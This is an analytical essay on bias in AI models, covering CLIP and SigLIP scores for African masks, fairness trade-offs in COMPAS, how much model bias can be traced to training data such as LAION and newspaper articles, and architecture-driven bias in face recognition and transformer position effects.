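Some of Picasso's cubist paintings borrow from African masks, which makes a rough symmetry test possible. Boisnard reports that in OpenAI CLIP, some of these paintings count as political, while all fifteen masks score below zero. The median mask scores −0.017, at least 0.017 below any painting that counts as political. In SigLIP, the two groups mix at the top of the ranking. The three highest masks score +0.052, +0.050 and +0.046, and the two highest Picassos +0.049 and +0.046.

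If a mask and a painting that borrows its form should be treated alike, OpenAI CLIP fails to do so, and SigLIP comes closer, at least for its highest-scoring masks. This fits Boisnard's remark that OpenAI CLIP reproduces the hierarchies of Western museums, but it fits less well with his charge of coloniality against SigLIP.

The charge that SigLIP treats African art as political and Western art as neutral concerns a different symmetry. SigLIP scores about 179 of the 301 works above zero, but at most fifteen of those are African masks, and European works by Picasso, Meidner and Russolo fill six of the top ten places. A proper test could compare the African masks with similar European objects, such as carnival masks, photographed against the same background. A large gap between their scores would be good evidence of unequal treatment.

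Both tests compare scores within one model, so the investigator doesn't have to choose a cutoff. The tests don't require a second model either, which counts against Boisnard's claim that only comparing models can reveal an emergent bias.

People can still dispute which cases are alike. A defender of OpenAI CLIP might say that a cubist painting belongs to a European quarrel about art and a carved mask doesn't. A critic might answer that a mask can carry political authority in its own society. But this dispute is narrower than the one about what "political" means. Two people who disagree about whether a mask is political may still agree that the answer shouldn't depend on its continent of origin.

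This defence of emergent bias weakens Boisnard's classification. A rule about which works deserve equal treatment comes from outside the model and its data, so a model that breaks it has a normative bias in the usual sense. "Statistical" and "normative" refer to the standard a model departs from, whereas "emergent" refers to how the pattern arose, so one pattern can be both emergent and normative. Boisnard's third kind of bias therefore differs from the other two, at most, in its origin.

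### What disagreement between models can show

Boisnard relies on disagreement between the models, not on a symmetry test. If OpenAI CLIP classifies a mask as apolitical and SigLIP classifies it as political, one of them must be wrong if there is a correct answer, but we can't tell which from the disagreement alone. Likewise, if ten models dated the mask to ten different centuries, at least nine would be wrong. But Boisnard says there is no correct answer to whether the mask is political, so he can't treat the disagreement as evidence of error.

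The disagreement does show that the photograph and the wording alone don't determine the result. That is enough for bias on the "functional" account Johnson (2024) defends in *Varieties of Bias*, where a bias is whatever guides a system to one conclusion when the evidence fits several. A shaded circle on a page, for example, could be a bump lit from above, a dent lit from below or a flat drawing. People usually see a bump because the visual system assumes that light comes from above. Likewise, the photograph alone doesn't force any of the three models' verdicts on the mask, so each model must have a bias in this sense.

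However, every system that learns from examples must make assumptions beyond its data. Johnson takes this point from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who argued in 1980 that a program can't otherwise generalise to new cases. Johnson therefore treats bias as neither good nor bad in itself. On this view, Boisnard is right that there is a bias, but the African masks and the assumption about light have the same standing until someone explains what makes one of them objectionable.

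Two other philosophers would resist this conclusion. Kelly (*In Defense of Bias*, 2025) replies to Johnson that many typical cases of bias don't involve gaps in the evidence. For instance, a judge who sees conclusive proof of innocence and convicts anyway is not filling a gap. Berker (*Comments on Kelly*, 2025) doubts that "bias" has a neutral sense at all, though Kelly accepts one for things like biased coins. If Berker is right, calling SigLIP biased is always a criticism, and Boisnard has to justify it.

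Two parties can also accuse each other of bias. Johnson notes that, on Kelly's theory, people see bias in others more readily than in themselves because they judge everyone, including themselves, by their own norms. Boisnard admits that words such as "colonialism" and "domination" in his axes reflect his own critical presuppositions. An art historian with other priorities could attribute the bias to the axis rather than the model, and the disagreement between models would not show who is right.

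An official ground truth does not always settle such disputes either. Fazelpour and Danks observe that the recorded outcome can be a biased stand-in for what people care about. If a university measures success partly by teachers' informal opinions of students, a model that predicts those opinions perfectly will reproduce any prejudice in them. The contrast between statistical and emergent bias is therefore less sharp than Boisnard suggests.

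### Biases that no rule states

Boisnard's claim that a bias can operate without anyone encoding it is better supported. Johnson demonstrates this in an earlier paper, *Algorithmic Bias*, with a simple program called k-nearest neighbours. The program classifies a new case by finding the k most similar cases in its training data and assigning it the most common label among them.

Suppose the program has to predict from people's ages whether they are good with computers, with k set to 5. For a new person aged 72, the five closest people in the data are 66, 69, 70, 74 and 78 years old. All of them except the 69-year-old are bad with computers, so the program classifies the new person as bad with computers by four votes to one. Its code only measures distances and counts votes, but the program behaves as if the stereotype that old people are bad with computers were written into it.

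Deleting age from the data may not help. Johnson imagines replacing it with people's trust in Fox News, a channel whose median viewer was 65. Older people would still tend to be grouped with those who are bad with computers, because trust in Fox News stands in for age. Johnson compares biases of this kind to a chess player's habit of always bringing the queen out early. The player may consciously choose every move and still be surprised to hear about the habit.

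The example supports only half of Boisnard's definition. Nobody wrote the bias into Johnson's program, but it comes directly from the distribution of the training cases, and anyone with the data could find it by plotting age against skill. Johnson also calls such biases emergent, so the word doesn't imply that a bias is untraceable.

### When agreed norms conflict

Agreed norms often fail to settle other cases of bias too, so the lack of one doesn't set emergent bias apart. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would commit further crimes. As Johnson recounts, COMPAS falsely flagged black defendants as future criminals nearly twice as often as white defendants. Such a gap seems to breach equal treatment, but a program can produce one while satisfying another reasonable standard of fairness.

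Four numbers describe how such a program treats a group:

- The base rate, p, is the share of the group who go on to reoffend.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- The false-negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the program fails to flag.
- The false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of people who don't reoffend but whom the program flags anyway.

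In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the program correctly flags (1 − FNR)pN of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. With a PPV of 0.8, for example, that is 0.2/0.8, or one false flag for every four correct ones. Multiplying the two expressions gives the number of false flags. Dividing by (1 − p)N, the number of people who don't reoffend, gives the false-positive rate:

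FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The first factor is the odds of reoffending in the group, the second is the number of false flags per correct flag, and the third is the share of reoffenders the program flags. If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and FNR, their false-positive rates must differ, unless the program never wrongly flags anyone or never flags a reoffender.

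Take two groups of 100 people, with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 40 | 16 |
| False flags | 10 | 4 |
| People who don't reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

In both groups, four out of five flagged people reoffend, so a flag means the same thing in each. But among people who would not have reoffended, those in Group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in Group B. The program is therefore biased by the second standard but not by the first.

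Lowering Group A's false-positive rate to 5 per cent would make the groups unequal on another measure. If the false-negative rate stayed at 0.2, the positive predictive value in Group A would have to rise to about 0.94, so a flag would be stronger evidence against someone in Group A than in Group B. If the positive predictive value stayed at 0.8, the false-negative rate would have to rise to 0.8, and the program would miss 40 of Group A's 50 reoffenders.

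Johnson cites a more general result by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who considered three conditions for programs that give people risk scores. A stated risk of 30 per cent should mean that, in each group, about 30 per cent of the people given that score reoffend. The average score of reoffenders should be the same in each group, and so should the average score of people who don't reoffend. When base rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect, no program can meet all three conditions, and neither can a human judge.

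The masks differ from this case in that Boisnard has not yet specified a standard as precise as the fairness criteria. An auditor can calculate how far a program departs from each criterion, even if people can't agree on which one matters most. If Boisnard specified which works should receive equal scores, a critic could dispute his choice but could also check the result.

### Political neutrality in language models

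Fazelpour and Danks expect reasonable people to disagree about which values an algorithm should follow, and even small differences in values can lead to different algorithms. One current disagreement is about political neutrality in language models. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, but many supporters of those policies would call that description partisan.

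AI companies define political bias differently. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test that gives a model paired requests from opposite political sides and checks whether it answers both equally well, which is a symmetry standard. OpenAI's test, published a month earlier, also checks for lopsided coverage, but it counts a model as biased if it presents political opinions as its own. A model that argued equally well for both sides and then added its own opinion could do well on the paired comparison and still fail OpenAI's test.

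Symmetry can also conflict with accuracy. If the evidence on a partisan question strongly favours one side, a truthful answer will be uneven, so the order's two requirements can be incompatible. The order also tells developers not to "intentionally encode" partisan judgments in a model's outputs. A political slant that formed unintentionally during training would not break that rule, but it could still break the broader requirement of neutrality.

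## How much of a model's bias can be traced to its training data?

Boisnard couldn't test his claim that emergent bias has no direct source in the training data, because OpenAI and Google keep the data behind two of his three models private. Researchers have run such a test for gender bias on LAION, a public dataset. A simple count of how often a word accompanies pictures of women or men predicts 60 to 70 per cent of the variation in models' gender bias from word to word. The rest may also come from the data, through links that the count misses. In word embeddings, researchers have traced some of those links to individual newspaper articles. None of this work covers a pattern like SigLIP's ranking of the African masks.

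### Counting women and men in LAION-400M

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) labelled the people in a dataset of 400 million image-caption pairs. Some images had disappeared from the web, so the researchers' copy held about 376 million. A detection program found 277 million people in it. The researchers discarded those less than 30 pixels wide or high, because programs and human annotators did not reliably agree on gender below that size. This left 200 million people in 108 million images.

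To label gender, they showed 3 million of these figures to three models that can describe images. They selected 100,000, nearly all of which the three models had labelled the same way, and used them to train a classifier with four labels: female, male, mixed and unclear. It labelled 97.2 per cent of the figures set aside for testing correctly. In 648 images checked by two people, the classifier never confused men with women, although it sometimes assigned a gender based on clothing when the person was mostly hidden. The labels record how people look in the pictures, which may differ from how they identify.

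Girrbach and colleagues then measured the bias in the data, using more than 2,000 words for social categories, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", that each occur at least 100 times in the captions. For each word, they took the images whose captions contain it, kept those that show only women or only men, and calculated the share that show women. If 100 images for "sailor" showed only women and 300 showed only men, the share would be 25 per cent.

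They then measured the bias in a CLIP model trained on the same dataset. A word's score is its average cosine similarity with images of women minus its average with images of men, divided by the standard deviation of the similarities. They fitted a straight line to predict a word's score in the model from its share in the data. The line accounted for 71% of the variation between words (R-squared) when the test images came from LAION-400M, and for 57% and 64% with images from two other collections. Eleven more CLIP models showed similar trends.

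The image generator Stable Diffusion gave similar results. For each word, Girrbach and colleagues used a prompt such as "a picture of a sailor" and calculated the share of women among up to 100 usable images. R-squared was 0.64 for version 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4. Both versions were trained on parts of the larger LAION-5B, so counts from LAION-400M only approximate those in their training data.

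Curves fitted the results slightly better than straight lines, raising R-squared by one to three points. In CLIP, the words that most often accompany men have a stronger male association than the straight line predicts.

Girrbach and colleagues couldn't establish how much racial skew passes from the captions into the models, because too few captions combined the chosen words with images of non-white people. The captions are clearly skewed, though. People whom the classifier labelled Middle Eastern appear with crime-related words about three times as often as their share of the dataset would suggest, and people it labelled Black about one and a half times as often.

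The line also fits the whole vocabulary better than it fits small groups of words. Among 59 crime words and 42 personality traits, the correlation between bias in the data and bias in the model was positive but low. An auditor therefore can't rely on the line to explain the bias of a particular word.

### What could explain the rest?

Some of the 30 to 40 per cent of the variation that the line leaves unexplained is probably measurement error, so the unexplained share is not a measure of emergent bias. In a category with 100 usable pictures, half of them of women, the measured share of women has a standard error of five percentage points. Even if the true relationship were a perfect straight line, random error that made up 10 per cent of the variation in the data measure and 20 per cent of the variation in the model measure would lower the expected R-squared to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

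The unexplained share also depends on the choice of test images. Changing only the images reduced it from 43 to 29 per cent for one CLIP model.

Indirect co-occurrence may also explain some of the bias, as when "engineer" is linked to stern faces through the word "serious". Girrbach and colleagues counted only direct co-occurrences, and they consider indirect ones the most promising way to improve the prediction. Training may also amplify biases or add new ones, but the other explanations could produce a low R-squared too.

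A high R-squared doesn't rule out distortion by the model either. If a model made every word ten points more male than the data, a straight line would still fit its scores perfectly, giving an R-squared of 1. Girrbach and colleagues noticed that words with an even balance of women and men in the data tend to lean male in CLIP. But this lean is hard to interpret because, as with Boisnard's cutoff at zero, the zero point of the score depends on the images and wording.

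### Amplification that shrinks when the captions match

Comparing a model with the wrong part of its data can create the appearance of amplification. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared LAION's images of 62 occupations with images that Stable Diffusion generated from four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They defined amplification as

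A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|,

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images. For engineers, T was 25 and G was 10, so A = 40 − 25 = 15 points. Stable Diffusion seemed to have made a male-dominated occupation much more male.

However, many captions state the person's gender, and the prompts did not. Caption writers often mention gender when it is unexpected: 68 per cent of the captions for female mechanics did so, against 30 per cent for male mechanics. Women made up 40 per cent of the engineers in pictures whose captions mentioned gender, and 10 per cent in the others. Captions that don't mention gender are the relevant comparison for these prompts, and the model's output was also 10 per cent women, so this comparison shows no amplification for engineers.

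Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with captions increasingly similar to the prompts. These are the averages for Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Training captions compared with the four prompts | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Most similar captions, without gender words | 4.35 |

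When they used the training captions themselves as prompts, amplification fell to 0.68 points. That test is lenient because some captions state the gender, and a model asked for a "female mechanic" only has to follow the instruction. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points, which is still small but statistically different from zero.

Matching the captions therefore removes most, but not all, of the apparent amplification. With the best-matched captions, 1.11 points remained for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". Wording can also reverse the bias. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women.

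The same mismatch may account for part of what Girrbach and colleagues couldn't explain in Stable Diffusion, because they counted captions with gender words but used prompts without them. It probably doesn't account for all of it, since they found many categories in which women dominate the training images but the model generates mainly men. In Seshadri and colleagues' data, captions for occupations with more women tended to contain fewer words identifying the person as female, so leaving out the gendered captions should not make those occupations look more male.

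### Embeddings as compressed counts

The importance of indirect links is clearest in word embeddings, where mathematicians can work out the geometry from the counts. In 2014 Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed what word2vec, a popular method for learning word embeddings, does in its most common version. The program never builds a table of how often words occur together, but its training is equivalent to compressing one. As *InfiniteWalk* (2020) sets out, the product of a word's embedding and a context word's embedding approximates

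log[P(word, context) / (P(word) × P(context))] − log b.

The first term, pointwise mutual information, compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance. The number b is the ratio of random word pairs to real ones in training. Levy and Goldberg's proof assumes that the embeddings have at least as many dimensions as there are words. In practice they have far fewer, but later work relaxed the assumption.

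A newer theory covers smaller embeddings. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, use a slightly different table, with the entry

M = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))

for words i and j. Suppose "engineer" occurs in one of every 1,000 stretches of text and "serious" in one of every 100. By chance, they would occur together in one of every 100,000. If they actually do so in three, M = (3 − 1)/½(3 + 1) = 1. The logarithm of 3, which is the pointwise mutual information, is about 1.1, so the two measures nearly agree.

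Any such table is a weighted sum of simple patterns, called eigenvectors, whose weights are called eigenvalues. An embedding with d dimensions keeps the d patterns with the largest weights and multiplies each by the square root of its weight.

A table for three words shows what is lost. "Serious" has an entry of 1 with both "engineer" and "stern". "Engineer" and "stern" occur together only as often as chance predicts, so their entry is 0. Each word has an entry of 2 with itself, which is the limit of the formula.

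| | engineer | stern | serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| stern | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| serious | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The largest pattern has a weight of 3.41. A one-dimensional embedding keeps only this pattern, and places "engineer" and "stern" at 0.92 and "serious" at 1.31. The product for "engineer" and "stern" is 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.85, although their entry in the table is 0. With all three dimensions, the product would be exactly 0, so the compression has linked two words that share only a neighbour.

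This supports Boisnard in one respect, because the embedding dimension is an architectural choice that helps determine which indirect links appear. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) likewise treats the dimension as the number of patterns that an embedding retains. But anyone who knows the counts and the dimension can calculate the indirect links, so they are still traceable to the data.

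Real embeddings contain stronger links than the direct counts imply. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, calculated how strongly each word's counts in Wikipedia tie it to one gender, and compared this with word2vec embeddings trained on the same text. "Nurse" had a female association of 0.190 in the text and 1.047 in the embeddings. For 68 stereotyped words, the average strength rose from 0.253 to 0.450. For 200 neutral words, it hardly changed (0.125 to 0.119), so a difference in scale between the two measures can't explain the increase.

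Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the increase to words that share many neighbours, as "engineer" and "stern" do in the small table. They didn't test this by removing the shared neighbours. The effect also varies between words. For example, "doctor" had a weaker female association in the embeddings than in the text.

In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) report that "king" still relates to "queen" as "man" does to "woman" even when the relevant word pairs are removed from the text. They explain this with a model in which each word has a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as "royal" or "female", that influence how often it occurs with every other word.

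Karkada and colleagues did something similar with the names of the months, which form a circle in many language models. They first explained the circle by how often two months occur together, which depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. In a table of these frequencies, each row is therefore roughly the row above it, shifted by one place. The patterns in such a table are waves. The two slowest waves, a sine and a cosine with a period of one year, give each month its place on a circle, with January opposite July.

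They then deleted every sentence in which two months occur together. The circle remained with a moderate number of dimensions, because the season also affects how often each month appears with many other words, such as "snow" or "harvest", and those co-occurrences are enough to reconstruct the order of the months. Karkada and colleagues prove that this robustness is expected whenever a hidden variable, here the time of year, influences the counts of many words.

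Searching only the sentences that mention two months would reveal no source for this circle. The circle would fit Boisnard's description of a pattern that nobody encoded and that is not directly traceable to the data, even though it comes from word counts. The result also suggests that deleting every sentence that connects engineers with men might not remove the connection from a model.

The exact theory applies to word embeddings that learn only from pairs of words. Its predictions for months and historical years also match the internal representations of large language models, but Karkada and colleagues did not study CLIP or social biases.

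### Tracing a bias to newspaper articles

If a bias comes from the data, we should be able to identify which documents contribute most to it. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) did this in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* for embeddings trained on 20 years of *New York Times* articles. They used GloVe, which fits embeddings to the logarithms of word co-occurrence counts. Their measure of bias, B, is an association test of whether science words lie closer to male words than arts words do.

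An article's contribution is B for the full collection minus B for the collection without that article. Retraining the embeddings for every article would take far too long, so Brunet and colleagues estimate the change. They subtract the article's word pairs from the table of counts and calculate how far each affected word's embedding would move to fit the new table if everything else stayed fixed. Then they recompute B.

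To check the estimates, the researchers removed groups of documents and retrained the model. The predicted and actual changes in bias agreed almost perfectly, with an R-squared of at least 0.985. Bias changed significantly for 38 of the 40 groups chosen for their predicted effect, compared with 2 of the 36 groups chosen at random.

Brunet and colleagues reversed the bias in GloVe embeddings by removing 0.07 per cent of the training articles. The same lists of documents also worked for word2vec. When they removed the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the bias, less than 1 per cent of the collection, the bias fell from 1.35 to 0.11, and the embeddings solved analogies about as well as before.

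The effect of most of the influential articles is easy to explain. "60 New Members Elected to Academy of Sciences", a list made up almost entirely of men, increased the bias, and an article about the pay gap facing women in astronomy reduced it. But some of the most influential articles used synonyms instead of the science and arts words in the test, so counting the test words would have missed them. In a smaller experiment on Wikipedia, removing the ten documents that Brunet and colleagues' method selected reduced the bias by 40 per cent, while removing the ten that a count-based method selected reduced it by 4 per cent.

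These figures probably understate how many articles are responsible for the bias. The test uses short word lists, and removing a few articles can easily move the embeddings of the rarer words, such as "astronomy" and "hers". A small number of articles can therefore change the test result a lot without changing much of the embedding space.

Some of the bias can't be traced to any document. Training on the same articles with different random starting numbers gave an average bias of 1.14 with a standard deviation of 0.12. The effect of a typical article is smaller than this variation.

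The method requires a numerical measure of the bias, such as Boisnard's political score for the African masks, but it doesn't require anyone to have encoded or predicted the bias. The calculation is harder for CLIP than for GloVe. Brunet and colleagues could treat each word's embedding separately in GloVe, but all images in CLIP pass through the same weights, so removing one caption can slightly move every embedding. Tracing the masks' scores would therefore require another approximation or a lot of retraining.

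### Which differences between CLIP models come from the data?

Boisnard compared only three models, whereas Ghate compared 131. Those 131 models covered 26 training datasets and 55 architectures, and ranged from 102 million to 5 billion parameters. Ghate ran 26 association tests on each model, which gave 3,406 results. The tests measure whether images or words for one group lie closer to pleasant things than those for another group. Some tests compare groups by race, gender or age, while others compare flowers with insects or musical instruments with weapons.

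A regression then estimated how much a model's dataset family, architecture family, number of parameters and dataset size each add to its score when the others stay the same. Most dataset families had significantly higher bias than the reference dataset, Conceptual 12M, whose creators replaced people's names with a general marker for "person". The largest coefficient, 0.608, was for datasets that a neural network had filtered for quality, so the bias may come partly from how people select web data.

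No architecture family had a significant effect at p < 0.01. The largest architecture coefficient was 0.158, with a p-value of 0.041, which would be significant at the more common threshold of 0.05. The result is therefore evidence that the dataset matters more than the architecture, but weaker evidence that architecture has no effect.

The coefficients for the sources of Boisnard's three models are close together:

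| Dataset | Boisnard's model | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebLI | SigLIP | 0.387 | 0.149 to 0.625 |
| OpenAI's private dataset | OpenAI CLIP | 0.351 | 0.161 to 0.541 |
| LAION | OpenCLIP | 0.333 | 0.125 to 0.541 |

The largest gap is 0.054, and Ghate counts a test result as a meaningful bias only if it is at least 0.2. Overlapping intervals don't prove that the datasets have equal effects, especially as all three depend on the same reference dataset. But these results give no reason to expect the large differences that Boisnard found. Either his political and colonial axes measure something that tests of pleasantness don't, or much of the difference he found comes from where he placed the cutoff.

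Differences can also cancel out in an average over 26 tests. Girrbach and colleagues describe a 2025 audit by Al Sahili, Patras and Purver that compared models of equal size, each trained on 400 million pairs. The model trained on LAION had more gender bias, and OpenAI's had more racial bias.

Ghate's regression can't separate the effects of the loss and the dataset, because it has no term for the loss. The WebLI models are SigLIP models, so their coefficient combines the effects of Google's data and the sigmoid loss. If the loss had a large effect, the data would have to offset almost all of it to produce a coefficient so close to the other two. That is possible, but the simpler explanation is that neither makes much difference to average bias on these tests.

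### Closed datasets and the EU's data rules

Of Boisnard's three models, outsiders can investigate only Stable Diffusion in this way. Google's researchers labelled gender and profession in a billion pairs from WebLI, but according to Girrbach and colleagues they published neither the labels nor enough detail to reproduce them. Even Stable Diffusion is only partly open, because version 1.4 processes prompts with a CLIP text encoder whose training data are private. Seshadri and colleagues therefore couldn't determine how much of the bias comes from that encoder.

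Anyone can search LAION's captions to test a guess about OpenCLIP, but only Google can test Boisnard's guess that captions about colonialism and resistance explain SigLIP's scores for the masks. Outsiders may therefore be unable to trace bias in a model with private training data, even if it comes from an ordinary pattern in the captions.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems, such as programs that select job applicants, to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Developers will also have to take measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose.

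These duties don't apply yet. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the main deadline for standalone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, but left the data-governance requirements unchanged (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo had hoped for lighter rules for these systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that the EU has mainly gained time.

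Examining the data as Article 10 requires could uncover much of the gender bias that Girrbach and colleagues predicted from direct counts. It could miss bias that depends on synonyms or shared neighbours, unless the developer also traces how the data affect the trained model. A company that builds a hiring tool on OpenAI's CLIP can examine the data it adds, but not the 400 million pairs from which CLIP learned.

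## Can training create a bias that the data do not show?

Yes, a bias can come from the network's design, its loss or the training procedure, and even a complete examination of the training data would miss it. Face-recognition networks trained on the same balanced photographs differ in how unequally they treat men and women, and language models tend to give less weight to the middle of a text because of how their layers are connected. But most of the well-understood cases involve error rates, word order or limits on what a model can output, rather than links between ideas like the one Boisnard sees in SigLIP between African masks and politics.

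### Face recognition with balanced data

A face-recognition program turns each photograph into an embedding and identifies a person by finding the closest photographs in its collection. Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, trained 29 architectures for this task on two sets of celebrity photographs, CelebA and VGGFace2. They balanced both sets by gender, so a shortage of women couldn't explain any difference in the results.

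Their main measure is rank disparity. A photograph's rank is the number of photographs of other people that lie closer to it than any photograph of the same person. A rank of 0 means that the program identifies the person correctly. Rank disparity is the gap between the average ranks of the two genders:

rank disparity = |average rank of men's photographs − average rank of women's photographs|

If four photographs of men have ranks 0, 0, 1 and 3, their average is 1. If four photographs of women have ranks 0, 2, 4 and 6, their average is 3, and the disparity is 2. The formula drops the sign of the difference, so a program that does worse on women gets the same score as one that does worse on men by the same amount.

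Dooley and colleagues trained each architecture between 9 and 13 times, for 355 runs in total. They varied the loss, the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights) and the learning rate (the size of the adjustments). Disparity varied a lot between designs, and accuracy predicted it poorly. Among models with an error rate below 30 per cent, the correlation between error and disparity was only 0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2.

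Dooley and colleagues conclude that biases are inherent in the architectures. Their results support a weaker claim, that the amount of bias depends on both the architecture and how it is trained. On CelebA, the network Xception65 gave its best trade-offs between error and disparity with a loss called ArcFace, while Inception-ResNet did so with two other losses.

Even when a dataset has the same number of photographs for each group, the photographs can differ in other ways. Women's photographs might vary more in make-up or hairstyle, for example, and some architectures might handle this variation better than others. The bias would then come from the photographs, and the architecture would determine how large it is. Dooley and colleagues cite earlier work in which even untrained networks with random weights showed similar biases. Those biases can't have come from training photographs, but they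 could have come from the photographs used to test the networks.

### Searching for a fairer network

Dooley and colleagues then let a program search for better designs. They started from the Dual Path Network, which had the lowest error on both datasets. Its basic block has three operations, and the program could choose each from nine options, giving 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 designs. The program also chose the loss, optimiser and learning rate.

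| Training data | Network | Error | Rank disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | best network from the search | 3.22% | 1.96 |
| CelebA | standard network with ArcFace | 11.30% | 4.6 |
| VGGFace2 | best network from the search | 3.66% | 0.23 |
| VGGFace2 | Dual Path Network | 3.56% | 0.27 |

The improvement is large on CelebA but small on VGGFace2, where the Dual Path Network makes slightly fewer errors. The search changed the training settings as well as the architecture, so these gains can't be attributed to architecture alone.

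The lowest disparity came from combining one of the new networks with an older technique, which randomly changes some training labels for the group that the program recognises better. This reduced the network's disparity from 2.18 to 0.03, but raised its error from 3.25 to 5.20 per cent. Luck may explain much of the reduction in disparity, because the same technique raised the disparity of two other new networks, from 2.27 to 5.46 and from 1.96 to 4.50.

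The new networks may also represent gender less clearly. When Dooley and colleagues trained a small classifier to read gender from each network's last layer, it was right 70 per cent of the time for the network found on VGGFace2, compared with 86 to 91 per cent for three Dual Path Networks.

### Later tests of architecture

Sheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) separated the causes more clearly in *Data-Algorithm-Architecture Co-Optimization for Fair Neural Networks on Skin Lesion Dataset*. Their networks diagnose skin diseases from photographs and are less accurate on dark skin. The researchers started with a standard network, MobileNetV2, and changed the loss, the balance of the data and the architecture in different combinations.

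| What they changed | Overall accuracy | Gap between light and dark skin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.05% | 23.3 |
| Loss | 81.34% | 21.1 |
| Data and loss | 82.14% | 15.3 |
| Architecture | 84.06% | 17.6 |
| Data, loss and architecture | 84.24% | 15.1 |

Changing the architecture narrowed the gap more than changing the loss did. But after changes to both the data and the loss, a new architecture narrowed the gap by only another 0.2 points, although it raised accuracy by about two points.

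That search gave most weight to accuracy. A second search, which gave most weight to fairness, reduced the gap to 7.8 points, partly by lowering accuracy on light skin. Accuracy on dark skin was 71.8 per cent, compared with 67.2 per cent for ResNet-34, another standard network, but accuracy on light skin was 79.6 per cent, compared with 83.0 per cent for ResNet-34. The overall accuracies imply that only about 1 per cent of the test images showed dark skin, so the results for that group are based on few photographs.

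*Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) trained networks of different sizes on balanced data. Accuracy varied less between demographic groups with larger networks, but for the standard ArcFace method, two measures of how unevenly errors fall on different groups got worse. A company could therefore report that a larger network had made its system fairer or less fair, depending on which measure it published.

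### Position bias in language models

The cause is much clearer here because researchers can derive the bias from the network's design. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token's representation with a weighted average of other tokens. Most language models also have a causal mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. This prevents the model from seeing the next word while it is learning to predict it.

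Suppose a text has three tokens, and each gives equal weight to itself and every token before it. After one layer, the third token's representation is one-third each of the first, second and third tokens. The second token's representation is half the first token and half the second, and the first token's representation consists only of itself. When the third token averages all three representations in the next layer, the first token is counted in each of them. The table shows how much each token contributes to the third token's representation.

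| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Two layers | 61.1% | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| Three layers | 78.7% | 17.6% | 3.7% |

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that with attention alone, the first token's share of influence approaches 100 per cent as the number of layers grows, whatever the text. They also trained small networks to find the right label in a list of eight labelled items. The right label was equally likely to be in any position, so the training data gave no reason to favour the beginning. The networks still did better when it came early, and adding layers made the bias stronger.

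Real language models don't ignore everything after the first token. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to residual connections, which carry each token's existing representation forward and add the result of attention to it. Suppose each layer in the three-token example keeps half of a token's old representation and takes the other half from attention. After two layers, the three tokens' shares are 31.9, 23.6 and 44.4 per cent, so the middle token now contributes least.

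This matches a known weakness called "lost in the middle", in which language models use information in the middle of a long text less well than information at either end. Herasimchyk and colleagues tested their theory on 30 combinations of models and datasets. The average discrepancy between predicted and measured influence was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the theory that leaves out residual connections.

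The pattern can exist before a model has seen any text. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) measured how strongly each input position influenced the output of a 24-layer language model with random weights. The beginning and end already had the most influence, and they still did in a fully trained model of the same design.

Chowdhury's claim is about influence, which is not the same as accuracy. In Wu and colleagues' small networks, accuracy was lower at the middle positions only when the training data favoured the first and last positions. The design creates a tendency that the data can strengthen or change in shape.

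Position bias can also harm people. If an employer gives a language model twenty job applications in one prompt, the model may give less weight to those in the middle, which breaks the rule of treating like cases alike. If the applications are in alphabetical order, this could harm people with particular surnames, as happened in the Toronto schools.

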